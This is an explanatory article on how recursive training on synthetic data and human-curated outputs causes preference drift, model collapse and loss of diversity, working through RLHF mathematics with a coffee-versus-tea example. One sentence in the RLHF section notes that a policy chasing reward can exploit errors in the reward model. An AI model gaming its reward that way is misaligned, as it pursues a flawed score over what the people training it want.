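# Preference drift and loss of diversity when AI models are trained on their own outputs and on human feedback

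## What is a recursive training loop, and where do human preferences enter it?

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn by imitating examples. At first, people made nearly all of those examples. Developers now also train new models on synthetic data, meaning text and images that earlier models produced. In a recursive training loop, this process repeats, so each new model learns partly from the outputs of earlier models. One pass of the loop, from one trained model to the next, is a generation.

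Widely used models are trained in such loops. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that made synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.2, an older model, learned partly from outputs of GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026).

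Human preferences enter the loop because people almost always select among a model's outputs before those outputs become training data. Users post the answers they like, paid reviewers pick the better of two replies, and developers run filters that imitate such choices. This selection is called curation. Over many generations, it may change what models favour and how much variety they show. A related problem is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' outputs degrade, above all by losing rare content. It can occur even without curation.

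### A model as a set of probabilities

A generative model assigns a probability to each possible output and draws one, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could end in "right", "around" or "back". The model is therefore a probability distribution over outputs, in which an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call the model a policy when they describe it this way during training.

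Suppose people prefer "coffee" to "tea" by 60 to 40 as an answer to the prompt "Please suggest a drink". A model trained on their choices could answer "coffee" 60 percent of the time, always, or hardly ever, and the next model may learn from its answers.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and human feedback

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text (more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for GPT-6 Astra) by adjusting its internal numbers. Its probabilities roughly follow the frequencies in the data. For example, if coffee follows requests for a drink suggestion three times as often as tea does, the model will tend to suggest coffee three times as often. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, which teaches it to respond as an assistant.

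The third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model on judgments of its answers instead of example answers to copy. The AI company Anthropic says that in its version, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard mathematics. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, and people mark the one they prefer in each pair. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each output a number (the reward) predicting how strongly people prefer it. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model (the policy) to produce answers with high reward.

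To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose an output with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward $r$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The split depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 50–50 split. A 60–40 split means that $e^{r(A)-r(B)} = 1.5$, a gap of about 0.41, and a 90–10 split means a gap of about 2.2. The gap is the same whether 60 percent of people always want coffee or everyone wants coffee on six days out of ten. A reward model of this kind therefore captures the size of a majority but not who belongs to it.

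A policy that chases reward without restraint can exploit errors in the reward model, so developers also penalise it for moving far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If the starting model splits its answers 50–50 between A and B, moving to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and moving to A every time gives 0.69. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. The divergence from a 60–40 split to a model that never says B is infinite, because that model assigns zero probability to an answer that has a 40 percent probability under the 60–40 split.

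Standard RLHF puts the two parts together. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of leaving it. No term in this expression rewards the policy for answering A exactly 60 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that the procedure can end in preference collapse, in which minority preferences almost vanish from a model's outputs.

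### Four routes back into training

**Web text.** People publish what chatbots write, and crawlers collect it. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages showed signs of AI authorship or substantial AI editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

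The second figure, 35 percent, describes only pages with a publication date. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have one, and Pew Research Center cautions in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT existed, presumably most of them by mistake, but that error is too small to explain the rise.

These pages matter for training because developers draw on the same archive. OpenAI lists Common Crawl text among the training data for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) does the same for Claude Opus 5. Both companies filter what they collect, so the share of AI text in their training data differs from the share on the web. Human preferences also shape this text before crawlers collect it. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models the public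 as a separate curator that keeps some outputs in circulation by upvoting and sharing them and lets the rest disappear.

**Model answers reused for fine-tuning.** Here the developer generates the data on purpose. OpenAI uses its released models, along with specialised internal and third-party models, to write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, especially where other data is scarce. Because some of these models come from third parties, a loop can involve more than one company. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes a less direct use, in which a preliminary fine-tuned model identifies the decisions where failed attempts at a task tended to go wrong. The developers then generate similar cases with corrected actions and train the final model on them, starting again from the pretrained version. The preliminary model is not part of the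 final one, but its selection of likely failures shapes the training data.

This kind of reuse can pass preferences from one model to the next without anyone stating them again. If RLHF has trained one model to suggest coffee nine times in ten, a successor trained to imitate its answers will also favor coffee, even without any human comparisons in its own training data.

Developers can use people's choices between model outputs to train a reward model, as in RLHF, or they can use the winning outputs as training examples. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference data for reinforcement learning and says that chats may enter training when users press a feedback button or otherwise give permission. For its later model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports hiring crowd workers for "preference selection".

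The clearest public example of outputs that users preferred becoming training data is a dataset of pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney produces four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks a favourite to enlarge. *JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 4,692,751 pictures with their prompts from Midjourney's public channel on the chat platform Discord. According to Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, only the enlarged pictures entered the dataset. Because the rejected pictures are missing, a model trained on JourneyDB receives the results of millions of human choices without any record that people made them.

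Ferbach and colleagues describe such a choice by extending the Bradley-Terry model from two outputs to a pool of $K$, where the pool size $K$ is the number of outputs shown together. Midjourney's is four:

$$P(\text{user picks } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)} + \dots + e^{r(y_K)}}$$

With the 60–40 rewards and a pool of two As and two Bs, each A wins 30 percent of the time and each B 20 percent, so A again wins 60 percent overall. If the pool has three Bs and one A, the A wins only one time in three. The outputs that survive therefore depend on both people's taste and what the current model shows them.

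Developers later used JourneyDB to train other models. *E-MMDiT* (2025), a paper on a small image generator, reports a training set of 11.1 million real photographs, 4.4 million JourneyDB pictures and 9.5 million pictures from another generator, FLUX. Clicks by Discord users in 2023 or earlier thus influenced what a different developer's model learned a picture should look like.

**Judgments by other AI systems.** People are slow and expensive judges, so developers often use a model instead. Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, a collection that includes synthetic images selected by a reward model trained on human ratings of generated pictures. In an optional last stage of training, the E-MMDiT developers rewarded their generator for a combination of two automatic scores, one for how well a picture fits its prompt and one, HPSv2.1, that predicts human preference. In the smaller-format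 version, the prompt-fit score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 but the preference score did not change, so rewarding predicted human preference had little visible effect in this case. Anthropic's listed methods include a counterpart for language models, Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles.

### How much of the data is synthetic

The strength of the loop depends on the synthetic share $s$, the fraction of a generation's training data that is synthetic. The rest is reference data, which comes from outside the current loop, usually from people. Published values vary widely. *MONET* (2026) reports that about 13 percent of its open dataset for training image generators is synthetic ($s \approx 0.13$). The E-MMDiT mixture has $s \approx 0.56$ in its first stage and $s = 1$ in its second, where the developers dropped the real photographs because many contained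 areas blurred for privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose $s$ for their models in their training summaries.

With this quantity the loop fits in one line. Write $p_t$ for the model of generation $t$, $\tilde p_t$ for its outputs after curation and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference data. If each new model learns its training mixture perfectly, then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-s)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}} + s\,\tilde p_t$$

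Ferbach and colleagues analyse this scheme, which is rewritten here in terms of $s$. Suppose the reference data contains answer A 60 percent of the time, curation has raised A's share of the synthetic answers to 80 percent, and $s$ is one half. The next model gives answer A 70 percent of the time, and its outputs go into the next round of selection. In real training, however, no model learns its data perfectly, and both $s$ and the judges change from one generation to the next.

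### Drift and narrowing

Such a loop can go wrong in two ways over generations. Preference drift is a shift in the outputs or values a model favours. Narrowing is a loss of variety in the outputs or values it expresses, whether or not the average changes.

Suppose a model suggests coffee 60 percent of the time and tea 40 percent, as people would. If a descendant several generations later suggests coffee only 40 percent of the time, its preferences have drifted to favour tea, against the majority, though its answers are as varied as before. If it always suggests coffee, it still favours the majority's choice but has lost diversity. Checking only the model's most frequent answer would miss the loss of diversity, and checking only variety would miss the drift. The KL divergence from the 60–40 split detects both changes, at 0.08 for the switch to tea and 0.51 for always suggesting coffee, but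 a single number cannot show which change occurred.

When a question has only two possible answers, a model can't lose variety without its percentages changing too, but with three or more it can lose variety while its average position stays the same. For example, a model that once gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing opinions 30%, 40% and 30% of the time may later give only centrist ones. Its average position hasn't changed, but the left-wing and right-wing opinions that made up 60% of its answers have disappeared.

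Always answering coffee can be defended as the better policy for a single reply to a stranger. With no information about the user, that answer pleases 60 users in 100. A model that draws its answers at random to match the population's preferences pleases only 52, because many users get the drink they don't prefer. Always giving the majority answer is harder to defend when somebody uses the model to learn what people in general want. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know what proportion of people prefer each. The policy is even harder to defend inside a training loop, because if a model never answers tea, the next model has no synthetic examples of tea to learn from.

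Sixty percent counts as matching people's preferences only for questions with no single right answer. If 40 percent of people get a sum wrong, a good model should still get it right every time, and a loop that moves the model from 60 to 100 percent correct has improved it. Comparison data does not separate matters of taste from matters of fact. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37 and 23 percent from two earlier studies with trained labellers, but these rates don't show how much of the disagreement came from differences in taste and how much from error.

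## What happens when a model is trained on outputs nobody has selected?

Without curation or reference data ($s = 1$), each model in the loop learns only from a random sample of its predecessor's outputs. If every model copied its predecessor perfectly, nothing would change. If the first model suggested coffee 60 percent of the time, every later model would too. Model collapse starts with copying errors, which carry over from each generation to the next.

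*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces collapse to three kinds of error. Sampling error arises because a finite set of outputs rarely matches the model's probabilities exactly. Capacity error arises when the model cannot represent the data even in principle, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two humps. Training error comes from the learning procedure itself, for example from a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers. The paper treats sampling error as the primary source of collapse. Sampling error recurs in every generation, whereas a capacity error on its own occurs only once, because the outputs of a single bell curve have one hump, which the next bell curve can fit exactly.

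### Sampling error in the 60–40 example

Suppose a model suggests coffee 60 percent of the time and tea otherwise, and each later model learns from 100 answers by the one before it. The first sample might contain 63 coffees. The next model then suggests coffee 63 percent of the time, so its own sample will contain 63 coffees on average, and nothing pulls the share back to 60. The share drifts until a sample contains only coffee or only tea, because a model trained on just one of the drinks never suggests the other. This takes about 135 generations on average.

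The average coffee share over many such loops stays at 60 percent because errors in either direction cancel out. So 60 percent of the loops end with only coffee and 40 percent with only tea, the minority's drink. Shumailov and colleagues state the general rule that the chance of a loop ending at a given answer equals that answer's share in the original distribution. Without selection, narrowing is therefore certain, but the direction of drift is random.

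Rare answers disappear first. An answer that makes up 1 percent of a model's outputs has a 37 percent chance ($0.99^{100}$) of being absent from a sample of 100, and if it is absent once, it is lost for good.

### The Gaussian case

Many outputs vary along a scale, such as how far to the left or right an opinion lies. The simplest model of such data is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that measures its spread. The standard way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. These are the sample's own average and its average squared distance from that average. Because the sample's average lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. With $n$ samples per generation, its expected value shrinks by a fixed factor each time:

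$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma_t^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, each generation loses an average of 1 percent of the remaining variance, so after 100 generations an average of about 37 percent is left. A few loops that keep much more variance raise this average, and the median loop keeps only about 13 percent.

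Meanwhile the mean wanders. Each generation adds a random step with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, and the steps add up to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2] = \left(1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{t}\right)\sigma_0^2$$

Sampling error both narrows the range of the model's outputs and shifts their mean. On average, the variance lost equals the squared distance the mean has moved. After 100 generations, the mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

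Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The average variance across loops never falls, because a few loops with very large variance balance the many that have almost none.

### Nine generations of a small language model

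Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and had it continue each 64-token stretch of the articles for another 64 tokens. These continuations formed a dataset of the same size for training the next generation. They scored each model by perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

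When they kept no original data, performance fell. They reported a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as levelling off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's perplexity. A rise from 20 to 28, which is 40 percent, fits that range. Individual outputs could be much worse than these averages suggest. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

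In a second setting, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data ($s \approx 0.9$), and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason for the smaller drop. The models generated text with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, rather than by purely random sampling. Beam search favours common wording, so it probably caused part of the narrowing.

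### Replacing old data or adding to it

Replacement, which discards all earlier data at each generation, is a severe test. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared it with accumulation, which keeps every earlier dataset and adds the new outputs. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reference data therefore came from outside the loop but not from people. By the fourth model, accumulation gives $s = 0.75$ and replacement $s = 1$. The table shows the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories, where lower is better.

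| Model and parameters | First model | Fourth model, accumulating | Fourth model, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which alone could explain the result. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the dataset for each new model but made it as large as the accumulated one. The fourth GPT-2 model reached a loss of 2.18, worse than the first model's 1.82, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the benefit of keeping the old data.

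The drink example shows why. The data starts with 100 human answers and gains 100 synthetic ones per generation. The second batch is half of the data when it is added, so a sampling error in it shifts the next model by only half as much. An error in the third batch is reduced to a third, and so on. The variance from each error scales with the square of its fraction, and the sum of these squares, $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Coffee's share therefore stays near 60 percent, with a standard deviation of at most 6.3 percentage points, however long the loop runs and even though $s$ approaches 1. Under replacement, each error passes to the next model in full, and the share drifts randomly until only one drink is left.

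Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same contrast for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between $d$ inputs and a noisy output. With $n$ data points per generation and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error of the $t$-th model is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\; t, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

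*When Models Don't Collapse* extends this bound to a wide class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also proves that collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly if some of its assumptions don't hold. In practice, accumulating data did not prevent all loss of diversity. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image model trained on faces, the error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated pictures.

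They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words. Ten rounds of replacement raised GPT-2's loss to 2.91 at the standard temperature of 1, and to 9.85 at 0.3. Lowering the temperature always shifts probability towards the likelier words, and more data doesn't correct this. A model with a 60–40 split in favour of coffee suggests it 79 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.3. If its successor learns that new split perfectly and writes at the same temperature, it suggests coffee 99 percent of the time. The majority's answer now takes over in every loop instead of three out of five, even though nobody has selected any outputs.

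### What counts as collapse

Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends on how collapse is defined, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three are based on how much the average error on real data rises: any increase, a catastrophic increase or an increase without limit. Four concern the distribution of the outputs: variance falls to zero, rare content disappears, distinct clusters vanish or merge, or the model produces things that the real data never contained. The eighth is a change in how fast models improve as their training data grows.

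Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same curve shows collapse. In an image-generation experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the curve as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, think the popular fear that future models will be useless rests on unrealistic experiments. Developers don't delete the old internet after each training run, their datasets grow, and their filters improve. Even under full replacement, the time until only one output remains grows with the number of samples, so at web scale it would take trillions of models. That estimate is less reassuring for rare content, because the web may hold a quadrillion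 tokens but only a few hundred statements of some minority view, and the relevant sample size for that view is the few hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues do expect models to lose rare content, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

Shumailov says in Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* that collapse is unlikely to affect users of commercial tools, because companies check closely for shifts in their data. He thinks people building small models are more at risk.

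The most pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob and colleagues, who proved, as *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. If Pew Research Center's estimate that 10 percent of web pages contain AI text is even roughly right, the web passed that level long ago. The proof is compatible with the accumulation results, because a model's error can stop falling even if it stays below a fixed limit.

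*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses a different criterion, the probability that a single run ends up more than a set distance from the truth. The corrected Gaussian loop is a good reason to use it, because the average variance across runs never falls even though nearly every run collapses, and a developer has only one run.

### One outside data point per generation

The preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. It proves that fitting such models by maximum likelihood to their own outputs always ends in collapse, and that outside data can prevent it. The work was published in *Physical Review Letters*, and in May 2026 King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that "as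 little as one data point from the outside world" could prevent collapse in all cases. That claim is broader than the preprint's result for exponential families, which requires an outside point in every generation. The preprint also says that the point's effect depends on the model.

"Prevent" also has a narrow meaning here. The model's parameters $\theta$ keep moving within a stable range instead of running off to an extreme. If each generation includes $m$ outside points from the true distribution $q$, alongside a much larger number of synthetic ones, then over the long run the parameters follow

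$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

For the drink question with one human answer per generation, this formula gives coffee an average share of 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The model never gets permanently stuck on one drink, but about 36 percent of the time it gives tea more often than coffee. Keeping the standard deviation to five points takes about 48 human answers per generation.

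Forty-eight human answers are enough whether there are ten thousand synthetic answers or a billion, because a larger synthetic sample reduces sampling error in the same proportion as it dilutes the human answers. That number is for a single question, and human answers about drinks don't steady a model's answers about politics. It holds only if the model has no other errors, such as the bias introduced by a low temperature. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than this theory allows for, and King's College London describes tests on them as future work.

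*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that training loops need more human data than earlier work implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and reports stable outputs when 90 percent of each generation's data is fresh ($s = 0.1$). These findings don't contradict the one-point theorem, because staying close to the original distribution is a stricter goal than avoiding an extreme.

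### Training less on what the model already expects

A second line of work changes how the model learns. In the preprint *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) observed that a fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to its own text than to text it has not seen. The method they introduced, truncated cross-entropy, therefore skips every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. This leaves the less predictable tokens, where rare content is more likely to be. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in which the method let models tolerate 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse.

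The researchers tested the new method on two models with about a billion parameters each, over six stages. At each stage, the current model rewrote the whole earlier dataset and the researchers added fresh human text, so that $s$ rose from 0 to about 0.85. They then asked the model to tell true from false continuations of passages from the oldest, most often rewritten portion. With ordinary training, accuracy fell below 75 percent between the first and second rewriting. With the new method, it fell below that level after about three. The 2.3 is therefore a ratio of stages completed before this drop, not of synthetic shares. The preprint's conclusion gives 1.7 instead.

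The gains on broader tests were modest, between 0.8 and 2.6 points on average at the last stage. On Wikipedia text, the method improved the Llama model's average by 1.9 points with clean data and by 1.7 points after five rounds of synthetic data. Those scores suggest that the method improves training in general, with no extra benefit over repeated rounds of synthetic data. The evidence that it resists collapse comes mainly from the fact-recall test.

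On the drink question, a threshold of 0.9 would have no effect while coffee's share rose from 60 to 90 percent. Above that, the model would skip the coffee answers and train only on the remaining tea answers. The method could keep tea from vanishing but would not preserve the 60–40 split.

### What loss and benchmark scores leave out

Most of these studies track loss, perplexity, picture quality or factual recall. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) also tracks the model's confidence. A model's preferences can change with almost no effect on any of these measures. If a model switches from choosing coffee 60% of the time to choosing tea 60% of the time, its loss on the drink question rises by 0.08, the KL divergence between the two splits. If such a choice comes up once in every thousand tokens of test text, the average loss rises by only 0.00008. By comparison, the loss differed by 0.65 between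 replacement and accumulation for the smallest model in the table. The switch would not affect scores on a school mathematics benchmark.

Low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's values have not changed. The experiments also leave out the selection that most synthetic data goes through before training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of outputs, as in RLHF, for future work.

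## Does one round of preference training already narrow a model?

In the previous section's loops, models changed because each one copied its predecessor imperfectly. RLHF changes a model's probabilities on purpose, usually before the model writes synthetic data for a successor, so the successor learns from the changed answers. The size of the change depends on the reward, the starting model, and $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from that model.

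### The policy that RLHF aims for

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, has an exact solution. The first step is to move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

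The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore gives each answer its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

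With only two answers, $Z$ cancels and a rule about odds remains:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(e^{r(A)-r(B)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a 60–40 preference, $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ is 1.5, so RLHF multiplies the starting odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the best policy suggests coffee (answer A), in percent.

| Coffee's share in the starting model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
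|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 98.3 |
| 60 | 69.2 | 77.1 | 98.9 |
| 90 | 93.1 | 95.3 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 86.5 |

Only the model that starts even and trains with $\beta = 1$ ends at 60 percent. A model that starts at 60 percent, matching the public, moves to 69 because the majority's preference counts twice, once in the starting model and once in the reward. A model that starts at 10 percent and trains with $\beta = 1$ still favours tea afterwards, even though the majority prefers coffee. A low $\beta$ largely overrides the starting point by making the model give the majority's answer nearly every time. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 majority for coffee would be enough to make the model always suggest it.

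In practice, $\beta$ can be lower than any value in the table. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used 0.05, which would multiply the odds by about 3,300. The table describes the optimum, but training can stop before a model reaches it.

### Bias with a perfect reward model

Xiao and colleagues argue that even a flawless reward model would not prevent skewed outputs, which researchers had often blamed on reward models that capture people's preferences badly. Every reward in the table is exactly right, yet nearly all the results differ from 60 percent. The optimum matches the reward model's split only if $\beta = 1$ and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does.

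Replacing the KL divergence in the penalty with another measure from the same mathematical family does not help much, because the starting probabilities still multiply the effect of the reward. Stopping early reduces the bias but does not change the training target. If the starting model never suggests tea, no reward can make the trained model suggest it, because zero times any number is zero. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

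Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven real starting models are by having two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. For most pairs, the starting model gave one answer nearly all of their combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the starting models are so uneven partly because the answers differ in length. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so if each token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

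After standard RLHF, the average KL divergence between the trained model's split among answers and the reward model's was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. For comparison, a model that always gives an answer to which the reward model assigns 11 percent probability has a divergence of about 2.2. A modified penalty that Xiao and colleagues designed to match preferences lowered both figures, but not to zero.

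These measurements compare exact strings of words. A model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability, so a large gap in probability between two particular replies doesn't prove that it has stopped recommending tea. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, in which language models answering opinion questions often put more than 99 percent of the probability on the dominant view. That result is closer to a collapse of preferences in the ordinary sense.

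### Raters favour familiar text

The starting model's habits can also enter through the reward itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer conventional text even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and more readily believe statements that are easy to process. Leaving out a noise term, the paper writes the reward as

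$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a base model, meaning one that has gone through pretraining only. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the likelier of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and measured how likely each answer was, per token, under two large base models. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival by this measure was rated more helpful about 59 percent of the time.

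Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, so it raises the share of common answers and lowers that of rare ones, as a low temperature does. Suppose people consider coffee and tea equally good, but the base model suggests coffee 60 percent of the time because people write about it more. With $\alpha = 0.57$, raters choose coffee in 56 percent of comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 6.7, and the best policy suggests coffee 94 percent of the time. This calculation works for one-word answers, but the estimates of $\alpha$ don't carry over directly to longer ones, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

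They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 54 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. That evidence is weaker, since it doesn't control for correctness and one of the datasets contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's. Even in the HelpSteer test, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model may assign a higher probability to clear writing. Some of the measured $\alpha$ could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

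*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias toward typical responses, because most raters share it. Even a reward model that estimated people's preferences perfectly would learn their taste for the conventional.

### Where in training the variety disappears

Kirk and colleagues made the earliest careful comparison of training stages. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than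 long ones.

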